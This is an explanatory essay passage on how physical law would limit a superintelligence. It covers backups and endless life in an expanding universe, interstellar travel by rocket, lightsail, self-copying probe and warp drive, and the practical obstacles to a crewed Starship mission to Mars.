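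In the example, adding one copy each time the elapsed time grows tenfold is slightly too slow, because the risk in each century then shrinks like 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and the sum of these has no limit. Adding two copies each time is enough, and someone who starts with two has about a 90 percent chance of surviving forever. Nearly all of the danger comes in the first nine centuries, when there are only two copies. They would need 8 copies in the thousandth century and 20 in the billionth, when the universe would be about eight times its present age.

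All this assumes that the copies fail independently, which Sandberg and Armstrong admit is very hard to arrange. Copies that orbit the same unstable star could all be destroyed with it. A large store of copies might attract terrorists, and a fault in the system that detects and replaces lost copies could ruin every one. People can guard against such a fault by keeping several replacement systems and monitoring those too. But if the chance of losing all the copies at once never shrinks towards zero, survival forever is impossible, however many copies there are. A superintelligence might remove one shared danger after another, but it would have to keep finding them forever.

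A shortage of raw material is a more distant problem. Nothing travels faster than light, so the number of copies could grow no faster than the cube of time, which is still much faster than a logarithm. But if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, only a limited amount of matter will ever be within reach. The number of copies would then eventually stop growing, and the risk would stop falling.

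### Whether the copy is the same person

Even a perfect backup of a person might not save that person. In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) asked whether a copy of his brain, with the same structure but made of different materials, would think it was him. The copy probably would, since it would have his memories, but it might be mistaken.

Suppose Anna makes a backup on Monday and dies in a fire on Friday. On Saturday technicians restore the backup, and a woman wakes up who remembers everything until Monday and believes she is Anna. Now suppose the technicians had restored the backup on Thursday instead. There would have been two women, and Anna, facing death on Friday, would have taken little comfort from knowing that the other one was safe. The woman who wakes on Saturday is exactly like the one who would have woken on Thursday, so it is hard to see why she should be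 Anna if the other one was not.

The philosopher Derek Parfit used cases like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to argue that what matters in survival is the continuation of a person's memories, character and intentions, which a copy can provide even if it is not strictly the same person. On that view, Anna has lost little more than four days. Someone who thinks a person is a particular living body will say that Anna died on Friday and a stranger now has her memories.

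No experiment could settle whether the restored woman is Anna, because she will say she is either way. A superintelligence might find a decisive argument. It might also conclude, as Parfit suspected, that the question has no definite answer in some cases, and then people would have to decide for themselves whether a backup is worth having. Replacing Anna's brain a few cells at a time would avoid the puzzle of two Annas, but she could still die in a fire.

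### Thinking slowly in a cold universe

Dyson wanted to know whether life could continue forever in an expanding, cooling universe, so he needed life to depend on its structure rather than a particular material. Beings made of flesh need warmth and liquid water, and they would eventually use up the fuel in their galaxy. Beings that could move into any material might adapt to the cold.

He assumed that such a being would think at a speed proportional to its temperature. At half the temperature, it would think half as fast but use only a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy. By cooling down further and further, it could spread a limited store of energy over an unlimited number of thoughts, much as someone who eats half of the remaining cake each day never finishes it.

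This simple version fails because of waste heat. The heat the being produces falls with the square of its temperature, but the most it can radiate into space falls with the cube. At half the temperature, it would produce a quarter as much heat but could radiate at most an eighth as much. Below a certain temperature, it would overheat. Dyson's solution was for the being to alternate between thinking and hibernating, with its radiator shedding heat throughout.

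In his worked example, the temperature and the share of time spent awake both fall as *t*^(−3/8). The amount of thinking and the energy used up to time *t* are then proportional to

thinking: ∫ *t*^(−3/4) d*t*, which grows without limit

energy: ∫ *t*^(−9/8) d*t*, which approaches a fixed total

A being's experienced time grows as the fourth root of the age of the universe, so the universe must become 16 times older for that time to double. But Dyson calculated that a society as complex as humanity could live forever on only about as much energy in total as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

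Memory would run out before energy did. A limited number of atoms can store only a limited number of digital records, so an immortal being would have to keep erasing old memories. Dyson thought immortality was hardly worth having if it meant erasing "all trace of one's origins". He suggested storing information in something continuous, such as the angle between two stars, which astronomers could measure to more and more digits as the stars moved apart. This capacity would grow only with the logarithm of time, so an immortal being could keep learning forever, but more and more slowly.

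### The objection from accelerating expansion

When Dyson wrote, astronomers assumed that gravity was slowing the expansion of the universe. In 1998 they found that the expansion is speeding up. The unknown cause is called dark energy. In the simplest theory, dark energy is a cosmological constant, meaning that its density never changes.

Krauss and Starkman (2000) argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that a cosmological constant makes endless life impossible. The constant fills space with extremely faint radiation at a fixed temperature, about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. A being could stay colder than that only by running a refrigerator, which would use more energy than it saved. Each thought would therefore require a minimum amount of energy. Since the expansion of the universe also carries distant galaxies out of reach, the being could collect only a limited amount of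 energy and have only a limited number of thoughts. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson's plan does not work if the expansion keeps accelerating.

They also thought the plan would fail in any universe that expands forever. A hibernating being needs an alarm clock, and a clock made from a limited number of parts always has some minimum risk of breaking. A constant risk like this eventually destroys any single body, and if the clock breaks, nobody is awake to mend it. More generally, they argued that each irreversible step of thought leaves a system in a lower energy state, and that a finite system has a limited number of lower states. Endless life would then be physically impossible for any intelligence, but they calculated that beings like us could in principle find enough energy to last more than 10⁵⁰ years.

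Dyson replied that the objection applies to digital computers and that life based on analogue ones could escape it. Freese and Kinney (2002), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, argued instead that if dark energy thins out even slightly as space expands, the minimum temperature keeps falling and new, lower energy states keep opening up. Life could then continue forever in many accelerating universes, though they admit that this part of their argument is speculative. As long as the expansion accelerates, distant matter stays out of reach, so no individual can keep adding to their memory. Each would have to forget or die, even if civilisation continued forever.

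### What the new measurements change

Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density. For a cosmological constant, *w* is always exactly −1. In 2025 the team behind DESI, an instrument in Arizona that maps galaxies, combined its data with observations of exploding stars and of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. The combined data favoured a *w* that changes over time, at 4.2 sigma. If dark energy were a cosmological constant, chance would produce a result that strong about once in 37,000 tries.

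The evidence has since weakened. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, explain that better calibration of the exploding-star measurements has reduced it to between 3.2 and 3.4 sigma. At 3.2 sigma, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about once in 730 tries, while physicists usually claim a discovery only at 5 sigma, or once in 1.7 million. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), using South Pole Telescope data, finds that two of the three main collections of exploding stars now give less than 3 sigma. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) gets 3.0 sigma after adding measurements of how galaxies cluster and how gravity bends their light. Lahav and Shah put the odds at about five to one in favour of changing dark energy, but give the Scottish verdict of "Not Proven". Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* reports that DESI's full five-year analysis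 should appear in 2027.

If dark energy is fading, the long-term outlook for life improves. In Lahav and Shah's example, the gravity of ordinary and dark matter overcomes dark energy again in about 6 billion years, and the expansion rate then falls towards zero. The minimum temperature is proportional to that rate, so it would fall too. That would remove the first of Krauss and Starkman's objections, but not their argument about finite systems. The example also extends a formula that cosmologists chose because it fits the past, and dark energy need not follow it in the future.

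Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions a remote chance that the expansion reverses and the universe collapses in a "Big Crunch". Dyson had considered this case and found no way for life to speed up enough to fit endless experience into the time left. He wondered whether intelligent beings could break open a collapsing universe by moving energy around on a cosmic scale. Lahav and Shah say that current data don't favour a collapse.

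Telescopes may be unable to settle whether life can continue forever. If *w* is constant, Freese and Kinney's argument requires it to be greater than −1, but the difference can be arbitrarily small. No instrument could distinguish −1 from a value that differs only in the hundredth decimal place, although life could continue forever with that value and not with −1. Settling the question would require a theory of what dark energy is. A superintelligence might well find one, but dark energy could turn out to be a cosmological constant, which would make *w* exactly −1.

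## Interstellar travel

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light years from Earth, or about 40 trillion kilometres, and today's rockets would take many thousands of years to reach it. Someone who expected to live for 1,400 years might not mind spending a century on a journey, but the distance would be the same. A superintelligence could redesign the ship, the engine and the route, but it would still have to work within the laws of nature.

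### Light speed and the travellers' clocks

Nothing can travel through space faster than light, so a ship or message from Earth takes at least 4.2 years, by Earth's clocks, to reach Proxima Centauri. A superintelligence on Earth would have to send a copy of itself to manage a colony there from day to day, because any news it received would be more than four years old and its advice would take another four years to arrive.

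The travellers' own clocks can show less time. Imagine a ship flying past Earth at 60 percent of the speed of light, with a flash of light bouncing between its floor and ceiling. The crew see the flash go straight up and down. People on Earth see it follow a longer, slanting path, because the ceiling moves forward while the flash is on its way. By their measurements, while the light covers 5 metres, the ship moves 3 metres forward and the flash gets only 4 metres closer to the ceiling. Everyone measures the same speed for light, so people on Earth must conclude that time on the ship passes at four fifths of the normal rate. In general,

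ship time = Earth time × √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

where *v* is the ship's speed and *c* the speed of light. At 60 percent of light speed, the trip takes 7 years on Earth and 5.6 on board. At 99 percent, it takes just over 4.2 years on Earth and about seven months on board. But at 10 percent, the crew save only 11 weeks out of 42 years.

*General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes* (Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron, 2026) cites an extreme example that the physicist Edwin McMillan published in 1957. If a ship kept accelerating so that its crew always felt their normal weight, it would cover 1.2 billion light years in 21 years of their time, while more than a billion years passed on Earth. By the end, each kilogram of the ship would carry as much energy as humanity would use in nearly 200,000 years at its present rate. McMillan concluded that the prospect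 of such travel was slight.

Ord (2021) adds in *The Edges of Our Universe* that near light speed, the energy of a collision with a grain of dust grows in proportion to how much the ship's clocks slow down. The ship also becomes much harder to stop.

### Carrying the fuel

A rocket moves by throwing exhaust backwards, and it has to carry everything it will throw. Most of the fuel it burns early on therefore goes into accelerating the fuel it will burn later. The rocket equation gives the result:

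final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

A chemical rocket could not reach a tenth of the speed of light, or 30,000 kilometres a second. Each time a rocket gains speed equal to that of its exhaust, its mass falls by a factor of about 2.7. The exhaust of a good chemical rocket leaves at 4.5 kilometres a second, so the rocket would have to do this nearly 6,700 times, and its starting mass would be about 10²⁹⁰⁰ times its final mass. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, too few to send even one atom this way. Doubling the exhaust speed would still leave a ratio of about 10¹⁴⁵⁰, and chemical bonds do not hold enough energy for a much bigger improvement.

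With exhaust at 3 percent of light speed, the ratio falls to 28. Stopping requires the same change in speed as setting off, and the ship must first accelerate its braking fuel to full speed, which squares the ratio to about 800. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates what more advanced engines might achieve, assuming they waste little of their fuel's energy.

| Rocket | Exhaust speed, as a share of light speed | Mass ratio for a tenth of light speed | Mass ratio with braking |
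|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 0.0015 percent | 10²⁹⁰⁰ | 10⁵⁸⁰⁰ |
| The 3 percent example | 3 percent | 28 | 800 |
| Nuclear fission | 4 percent | 12 | 155 |
| Nuclear fusion | 8.4 percent | 3.3 | 11 |
| Antimatter | 57 percent | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Nobody has built an engine that comes close to the performance in the last four rows. But no law of nature rules one out, so a brilliant engineer could make an enormous difference.

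Intelligence can do less to reduce a ship's kinetic energy. A 1,000-tonne ship travelling at a tenth of light speed has a kinetic energy (½*mv*²) of about 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules. That is about nine months of world energy use, which is roughly 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year. A rocket would need far more, because most of the energy goes into the exhaust. If its exhaust moved at 3 percent of light speed and it carried fuel for braking, it would need more than 50 years of world energy use. A superintelligence could cut that waste with a better engine, but it could reduce the ship's kinetic energy only by making the ship lighter or slower.

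### Leaving the fuel at home

The rocket equation applies only to ships that carry their own fuel. Light pushes gently on anything that reflects it, and in 1962 the physicist Robert Forward proposed using a powerful laser to push a sail to the stars. The laser and its power supply would stay behind. Breakthrough Starshot, a project that the billionaire Yuri Milner announced in 2016, took up the idea with very small sails.

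Parkin (2018), in *The Breakthrough Starshot System Model*, calculated the cheapest design for a probe that travels at a fifth of the speed of light. The craft weighs 3.6 grams, including a one-gram payload, and its sail is 4.1 metres across. A laser array 2.7 kilometres wide pushes it for nine minutes with up to 200 gigawatts of light, initially accelerating it at 14,900 times Earth's gravity. The craft then coasts for 22 years to Alpha Centauri, the group of three stars that includes Proxima, and flies past without stopping. Its signals take more than four years to reach Earth. The array costs $8 billion, but the electricity for each launch costs only $6 million, so the owners could send many probes.

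Engineers can get around some limits, such as the one that distance puts on steering. By the end of the nine minutes, light takes over two minutes to reach the craft and return. A sail can veer off within milliseconds, so nobody at the laser, however intelligent, could correct its course in time. The sail has to steer itself. *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (Benford, 2026) describes flat sails covered with tiny structures that scatter the light sideways, which pushes a drifting sail back towards the middle of the beam. Small cone-shaped sails have already stayed on a microwave beam in the laboratory.

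The project stopped before anyone built the array. According to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, most of the $100 million Milner promised never appeared. The physicist Philip Lubin, whose ideas had inspired the project, said his group received less than $200,000 over eight years. Benford, who worked on Starshot from the start, replied in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026) that the organisers paused the project in 2024 but have not cancelled it. He estimates that the first phase cost $25 million and thinks it achieved its purpose of looking for obstacles that would make the plan impossible.

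Despite their titles, the two accounts partly agree. Scientific American also reports that the researchers found nothing technically wrong with the basic plan. Benford admits that most of the solutions exist only as concepts and still need experiments. He estimates that the laser array is about 100,000 times beyond today's technology in size and power. Parkin's $8 billion figure assumes lasers at one cent per watt, 10,000 times cheaper than when he wrote. Benford thinks prices still have to fall by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

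A superintelligence might well design a better sail and a cheaper laser, but somebody would still have to pay for millions of them. Other countries would also have to accept a 100-gigawatt laser that could serve as a weapon. Scientific American suggests that only international cooperation and trust could solve that problem.

### Probes, crews and generations

Starshot works because its craft weighs so little. At a fifth of light speed, the craft has less than a ten-millionth of the kinetic energy of the 1,000-tonne ship at a tenth of light speed. But a gram of payload cannot do much. Starshot aimed to send back 100 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph.

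Heavier probes could send back more data, but they would take longer to arrive. Benford reports that in the most economical designs, a probe 10,000 times heavier travels a tenth as fast. A 36-kilogram craft would then take about 220 years to reach Alpha Centauri. Parkin (2022), in *Cost-Optimal Laser-Accelerated Lightsails*, considered payloads of up to 100 kilograms travelling at a thousandth of light speed. That is very fast for exploring the outer solar system, but reaching Alpha Centauri would take more than 4,000 years.

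People cannot survive 14,900 times normal gravity. A ship accelerating at normal gravity, which they could tolerate, would take 35 days to reach a tenth of light speed, and by then it would be ten times as far away as Neptune. The beam would have to stay focused on the sail over that distance. A sail one kilometre wide would need a laser array about 26 kilometres wide, by Parkin's formula. Pushing 1,000 tonnes at that acceleration would require the light hitting the sail to carry nearly 80 times the power the world now uses.

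Parkin is still hopeful about such voyages. He argues, as Benford reports, that energy production has doubled every 40 years since 1800, which could put the simplest crewed missions within reach by the end of this century. If that trend continued, the world would produce almost four times as much energy in 2100 as it does today, but this would be only about a twentieth of the power needed to push the 1,000-tonne ship that hard. A lighter ship or a gentler push would need less power, but the crew would also need a way to stop, since there is no laser at Proxima Centauri to slow them down.

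A crew who set off at age 25 and travelled at a tenth of light speed would be 67 on arrival. A ship that houses several generations can go more slowly. At 1 percent of light speed, the journey takes 420 years, and even with braking, a rocket with exhaust at 3 percent of light speed needs to weigh only about twice as much at the start as at the end. But a generation ship would have to be much bigger, and one weighing a million tonnes would carry ten times as much energy as the smaller, faster ship.

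Its other problems are harder to calculate. Air, soil and machinery would have to last for 420 years without new supplies, and nobody can fully test that in less than 420 years. About 15 generations would live on board, and only the first would have chosen to go. A faster ship might also overtake them. If engineers on Earth needed another century to build a ship that flew at a tenth of light speed, the second ship would still arrive 278 years before the first. A superintelligence that expected to invent better engines soon might therefore advise everyone to wait.

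If people could live as computer programs, a crew could weigh almost nothing. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that one gram of diamond, using two kinds of carbon atom as 0s and 1s, could store roughly all the world's data and the minds of everyone in Britain. The machinery to run those minds would weigh more. Some people would also deny that the copies were the same people as the originals.

### Machines that copy themselves

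Armstrong and Sandberg then asked what it would take to settle every galaxy within reach. They proposed a machine that lands on an asteroid, builds copies of itself from the material there and sends them on. They assumed it would weigh 30 grams. An acorn weighs about a gram and can build an oak tree, which makes more acorns. They also considered a 500-tonne machine, based on a detailed design from 1980.

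Fixed launchers near the Sun would accelerate the probes, so the probes would need fuel only for braking. But braking takes so much fuel that a fusion-powered probe would have to weigh nearly 14 tonnes to stop a 30-gram payload from 80 percent of light speed. Dust could also destroy probes. At 99 percent of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits as hard as a grenade, so Armstrong and Sandberg would send 40 of their fastest probes to each galaxy to make sure that one arrived.

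The power would come from solar collectors all around the Sun, which machines would build by taking Mercury apart. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the energy to make more collectors, which would supply energy to make still more. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, Mercury would be gone in 31 years. Launching two fusion-powered probes towards each of 760 million galaxies would then take all the power from the collectors for six hours. With the 500-tonne machine, the launches would take about 11,400 years, which is still short compared with the journey.

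The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on machines that can copy themselves from raw rock and on the assumption that people can automate any task they can perform. Like Deutsch's universal constructor, such a self-copying machine does not exist yet, and a rocket would have to carry the first solar panels to Mercury. But a superintelligence might be able to design the machine. The case for superintelligence is strongest here, because one working machine could supply all the labour that followed.

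Some indirect evidence also counts against the plan. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that civilisations in more than 2.5 million galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now if they had set off two billion years ago at half the speed of light. Nobody has seen any sign of them, perhaps because intelligent life is extremely rare or because settling galaxies is harder than it looks.

### Galaxies beyond reach

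Because the expansion of space is speeding up, most galaxies are already too far away for any probe to reach. Ord calculates that light leaving Earth today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5 percent of those astronomers can observe. *A Map of the Universe* puts the boundary at a redshift of 1.69, which means that light from a galaxy there reaches Earth stretched to 2.69 times its original wavelength.

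A ship that kept up half the speed of light could travel about 8 billion light years, half as far as light could. If it coasted instead, the expansion of the universe would gradually slow it relative to the galaxies it passed, and its range would be only about 4 billion light years, according to Armstrong and Sandberg's figures.

About three galaxies become unreachable every year. Ord does not think this is a reason to hurry, because three is only about one part in 5 billion of the total. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the ships faster by even that fraction. After about 150 billion years, however, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would still be reachable.

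These figures hold only if dark energy stays constant. If it is weakening, and DESI has found tentative evidence that it is, more galaxies may be within reach. Greater intelligence would not bring the rest within reach, because even a message sent at the speed of light would never arrive.

### Bending space

Expanding space can carry two galaxies apart faster than light, although neither outruns a ray of light passing next to it. In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre used the same principle to describe a warp drive. Space would shrink in front of a bubble and expand behind it, carrying a ship inside to its destination before light travelling outside the bubble could get there. Clocks on board would run at the same rate as clocks at home.

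General relativity lets physicists choose almost any shape of space and calculate what matter would produce it. Alcubierre's bubble needs negative energy, meaning a region with less energy than empty space. Ordinary matter obeys the weak energy condition, which says that no observer measures a negative energy density. Quantum theory allows only tiny exceptions. The crew could not create or steer a faster-than-light bubble from inside, because no signal from them could reach its front edge. One analysis found that radiation would build up at the bubble's edge and probably destroy the bubble.

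In 2021 Erik Lentz and other physicists published warp drive designs that seemed to need only positive energy. They had calculated the energy for one set of observers, but observers moving past the same region can measure negative energy there. *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives* (2025) finds that this happens in Lentz's design. A later proposal used a hollow shell of matter and stayed below light speed. Its designers assumed that the pressure at the shell's inner surface was positive, but Barzegar and colleagues show that it would have to be negative.

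Barzegar and colleagues list 37 errors in writings on warp drives. They also prove that the standard kind of warp drive cannot exist in any universe whose state at one moment determines everything later. Their objection therefore goes beyond the shortage of negative energy.

The proofs have gaps. *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes* (2026) mentions a faster-than-light design made of thin membranes that satisfies the weak energy condition and falls outside the assumptions of an important earlier proof. Barzegar and colleagues accept that a warp drive might avoid negative energy if space did not become flat far from it, but they warn against basing any technology on that. Other loopholes do not work. *The Warp Drive* (2025) presents solutions that need no matter, but in the simplest one, the warp is the same everywhere at right angles to the direction of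 travel, so it does not form a bubble around a ship. Its curvature is also zero, which means it is ordinary flat space described in unusual coordinates.

Even a warp drive with positive energy would raise the problem of time travel. According to relativity, if a ship travels faster than light for one observer, then for some others it arrives before it leaves. With two such ships, someone could receive the reply to a letter before writing the letter. Many physicists suspect that some law prevents this, but nobody has proved it.

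### What new physics might change

A superintelligence might discover that relativity is incomplete, which most physicists already believe because nobody has fully reconciled it with quantum theory. But a new theory has to agree with the old one wherever experiments have confirmed it. For example, engineers still use Newton's laws to build bridges, a century after Einstein replaced them.

Experiments have tested the light-speed limit thoroughly. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva gives protons about 7,000 times as much energy as they have at rest, and they still travel about 3 metres a second slower than light. In 2011 physicists in Italy reported that particles called neutrinos had arrived 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have, but a loose cable had caused the error. Any way around the limit probably involves conditions that nobody has yet produced, such as large amounts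 of negative energy. Producing those conditions might be as hard as any interstellar voyage made without them.

New physics can also show that travel is more limited than people thought. Until 1998, astronomers believed that the expansion of the universe was slowing down, which would have allowed a traveller with enough time to reach any galaxy.

The hope of new physics justifies paying for research, but not promising that superintelligence will take people to the stars quickly. Starshot's lasers need to become at least 100 times cheaper, and perhaps 10,000 times, but that would not contradict any known law of physics.

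## A crewed mission to Mars

A crewed mission to Mars would not break any known law of physics either, and Mars is far easier to reach than another star. At its closest, Mars is about 55 million kilometres away, while Proxima Centauri is more than 700,000 times as far away. Robots have landed on Mars since the 1970s. A space colony of the kind Altman promised would probably be there or on the Moon. For more than seventy years, engineers have drawn up plans to send people to Mars, but nobody has gone.

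### Plans since the 1950s

Wernher von Braun, who later led the development of the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, worked out the first detailed plan in *The Mars Project*, published in German in 1952. Ten ships would carry 70 people. Ferry rockets would first fly 950 times to bring the parts and propellant into Earth orbit. At Mars, a glider on skis would land on the polar ice, and its crew would drive 6,500 kilometres to the equator to level a runway for two more gliders.

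Astronomers then thought that the air pressure on Mars was nearly a tenth of Earth's. In 1965 the probe Mariner 4 found that it was less than a hundredth, so the wings von Braun had designed would have been far too small.

In August 1969, less than two weeks after the first Moon landing crew came home, von Braun presented a NASA plan to land people on Mars in 1982. The plan relied on nuclear engines, which engineers had already run on test stands. President Richard Nixon chose the cheaper space shuttle instead. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed going back to the Moon and then on to Mars. NASA estimated that this would cost roughly $500 billion over two or three decades, and Congress refused to fund it.

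The engineers Robert Zubrin and David Baker responded with a much cheaper plan called Mars Direct. A robotic ship would fly to Mars first and make the propellant for the trip home, mostly out of Martian air, so all the ships could be far smaller. NASA used the idea in its later designs. Better thinking had made a practical problem much easier, but there was still no money for the mission.

Since then the destination has changed with the president. Barack Obama redirected NASA from the Moon to Mars in 2010, and Donald Trump redirected it to the Moon. *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) recounts that Trump then promised in January 2025 that American astronauts would plant the flag on Mars. Congress pressed NASA to keep its Moon programme, on which it had already spent billions, according to The Business Times' *Trump signs memo to help drastically boost US commercial space launches*.

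Von Braun's first plan would have failed because he didn't know how thin Mars's air was. Presidents and Congress stopped the later plans over money and priorities before they could be tried.

### Starship in late 2026

Starship, which Elon Musk's company SpaceX is developing, is the rocket closest to making the trip. It has two stages, a booster and an upper stage that would carry the crew and land on Mars. City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* puts SpaceX's investment in Starship at $15 billion. SpaceX lost three upper stages in a row in early 2025, and Starship's first successful orbital flight came only in September 2026.

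On Starship's 15th test flight, in November, the upper stage circled Earth 14 times before mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* reports that a low-fuel alarm cut short the booster's return, so SpaceX has not yet recovered both stages from one flight. The next flight could come on December 16 or slip into 2027, according to TuttoTech's *Starship Flight 16 potrebbe arrivare il 16 dicembre* (2026).

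Starship uses most of its propellant to reach orbit, so it can't go on to the Moon or Mars until other Starships have refilled it there. Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026) explains that spacecraft have transferred ordinary fuels to each other since 1978, but nobody has moved hundreds of tonnes of supercold methane and oxygen from one ship to another. SpaceX has moved a few tonnes of oxygen between the tanks of a single Starship and plans its first transfer between ships for early 2027.

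Nobody knows how many refuelling flights a mission would take. For a Moon landing, NASA's safety panel calculates 22 and Musk expects 6 to 8, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX Starship Will Need To Re-Fuel 22 Times In Space*. The estimates differ partly because liquid propellant boils away while it is stored in orbit. Suppose an orbiting depot has to hold 1,200 tonnes, each tanker brings 100 tonnes and 10 tonnes boil away every week. Filling the depot takes 14 tankers if one launches every week and 23 if one launches every five weeks. If one launches every ten weeks, the depot never fills. Starship currently flies only once every couple of months, so SpaceX needs more frequent launches as well as better insulation.

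The American government has set dates and budgets for the Moon, but not for a crewed mission to Mars. NASA wants to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028 and spend about $20 billion on a base there over seven years. The Planetary Society's *Ignition* (2026) describes a nuclear-powered robotic mission to Mars that would launch before the end of 2028 and release helicopters to look for landing sites and ice. The White House's August *National Space Transportation Policy* (2026) directs NASA only to "explore commercial architectures" for taking people to Mars and back. NASA may even send a spare Mars rover to the Moon, according to ABC News' *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans* (2026).

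Musk has also put the Moon ahead of Mars. He had promised five uncrewed Starships to Mars in 2026 and a crew in 2028, but in February 2026 he said that SpaceX would build a city on the Moon and start building one on Mars in "about 5 to 7 years". He said that a ship can leave for the Moon every 10 days and get there in two days, but can leave for Mars only every 26 months and takes six months to arrive. SpaceX would therefore get about 78 chances to try something on the Moon for every one on Mars.

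### Three landings in 52 months

Earth goes round the Sun in 365 days and Mars in 687, so Earth overtakes Mars about every 26 months. Each time, a launch window of about a month lets a ship make the trip with the least fuel, as Space Daily's *Five uncrewed Starship rockets are projected to launch toward Mars* (2026) explains. A crew would then usually have to spend about 500 days on Mars before the planets lined up for the journey home.

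One of these windows opened in November 2026. As late as January, SpaceX still hoped to use it, and Musk put the chance of being ready at 50/50, according to ARY News' *SpaceX Mission Mars targets late 2026 for first uncrewed Starship landing* (2026). The only Starship that flew in November carried satellites into Earth orbit.

Suppose SpaceX needs three landings to get the design right, and each has to use what engineers learned from the one before. The first ship leaves in month 0 and crashes in month 6. A superintelligence might find the fault within an hour and have a better design by that evening, but the new ship can't leave until the next launch window, in month 26. It lands in month 32, and the third lands in month 58. The three landings span 52 months however clever the designer is, and *n* landings span 26 × (*n* − 1) months. If the first ship left in the window around the end of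 2028, the third would land in late 2033 and a crew could follow in 2035.

SpaceX flew Starship's 15 test flights in 43 months and changed the design many times along the way. At one flight per Mars launch window, the same series would have taken just over 30 years.

Launch windows depend on the ship's engine as well as the positions of the planets. A ship with a much more powerful engine could leave at other times and fly a less fuel-efficient route, so a superintelligence that designed such an engine could shorten the wait. But somebody would have to build and test it first.

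### Getting a crew there and back

Radiation may be the hardest remaining problem to solve by thinking alone. On the way to Mars in 2011 and 2012, an instrument inside NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 1.8 millisieverts (mSv) a day, as much as 18 chest X-rays. On the surface, it measured about 0.64 mSv a day. At those rates, 360 days of flight and 500 days on Mars would add up to about 970 mSv. NASA's limit for an astronaut's whole career is 600 mSv, which the flights alone would exceed. Halving the flight time and burying the living quarters deeply enough to halve the surface dose would reduce the total to about 480 mSv.

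A superintelligence could help with both, but someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. NASA chose its limit to keep the added risk of dying from cancer to about 3 percent, and it could accept a higher risk if the astronauts did. But the astronauts would not know exactly what risk they were accepting, because the only people who have travelled beyond Earth's magnetic field are those who flew to the Moon, and they were each away for less than two weeks.

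Landing mainly needs more testing. The heaviest rover on Mars, Perseverance, weighs about one tonne, and a crewed mission would have to land tens of tonnes. The Martian air is thick enough to heat a ship dangerously but too thin to slow a heavy one enough. Perseverance came down on a parachute 21.5 metres across. With the same area per tonne, a parachute for 50 tonnes would be about 150 metres across, and it would have to open at supersonic speed.

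SpaceX plans to land its ship without parachutes, using air resistance against the ship's belly to slow it down, then firing its engines. The company's smaller Falcon 9 boosters have fired their engines at supersonic speed in Earth's thin upper air hundreds of times, which is good evidence that the method can work. But nobody has tried it on Mars, and people on Earth couldn't help during the landing because a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to arrive.

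Supplies are less of a problem than repairs. Four people need about 3 tonnes of oxygen and 6 tonnes of food for 860 days, and equipment on the International Space Station already recovers 98 percent of the crew's water. But the station regularly gets spare parts from Earth, and its crew can get home within hours. Engineers can be sure that a water pump lasts 860 days only if they run it, or a good stand-in for it, for that long. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one pump in 100 will fail, they would have to run about 300 without a failure. They could run all 300 at once, so they would need money and 860 days. A better designer might build a pump that the crew could repair with a few simple parts.

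Then the crew has to leave again, and nobody has ever launched a rocket from Mars. Each tonne that returns to Earth would need about four tonnes of propellant, so a 150-tonne ship would need about 600. The crew or their robots could make it from carbon dioxide and water:

CO₂ + 2H₂O → CH₄ + 2O₂

Making the ship's propellant on Mars would take nearly 300 tonnes of ice and, if half the energy were wasted, about 340 kilowatts of continuous power for 500 days. The chemistry has been known for more than a century, but the only machine that has made oxygen on Mars, an instrument on the Perseverance rover, produced 122 grams in total. The ship would need nearly four million times as much. Someone would also have to pay for the power station, the mining equipment and the trials.

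Estimates of the total cost vary widely. In 2019 the Science and Technology Policy Institute, which advises the White House, estimated that a crewed flight to orbit Mars without landing would cost about $120 billion. That is about five years of NASA's entire budget. In April 2026 the White House proposed cutting that budget by 23 percent (Wattles, 2026, *As 4 astronauts aim to make history at the moon*). Congress had rejected a nearly identical cut the year before.

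Reusable ships could make the mission much cheaper, but SpaceX is less confident about its plans in legal filings than Musk is in public. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* quotes the company's warning to investors that its plans for industry on the Moon and beyond involve "unproven technologies" and may never be profitable. Musk has a personal reason to try anyway, because part of his pay depends on a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people, according to Fortune (2026).

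### Fewer trials

A superintelligence might not need three landings. In 2012 NASA lowered Curiosity to the ground on cables from a hovering rocket stage. Nobody could rehearse the whole manoeuvre on Earth, where gravity is stronger and the air much thicker, yet it worked the first time. Engineers had simulated it repeatedly, using what they had learned from earlier landers. A better simulation could replace more trials, as long as it included everything that would affect the outcome.

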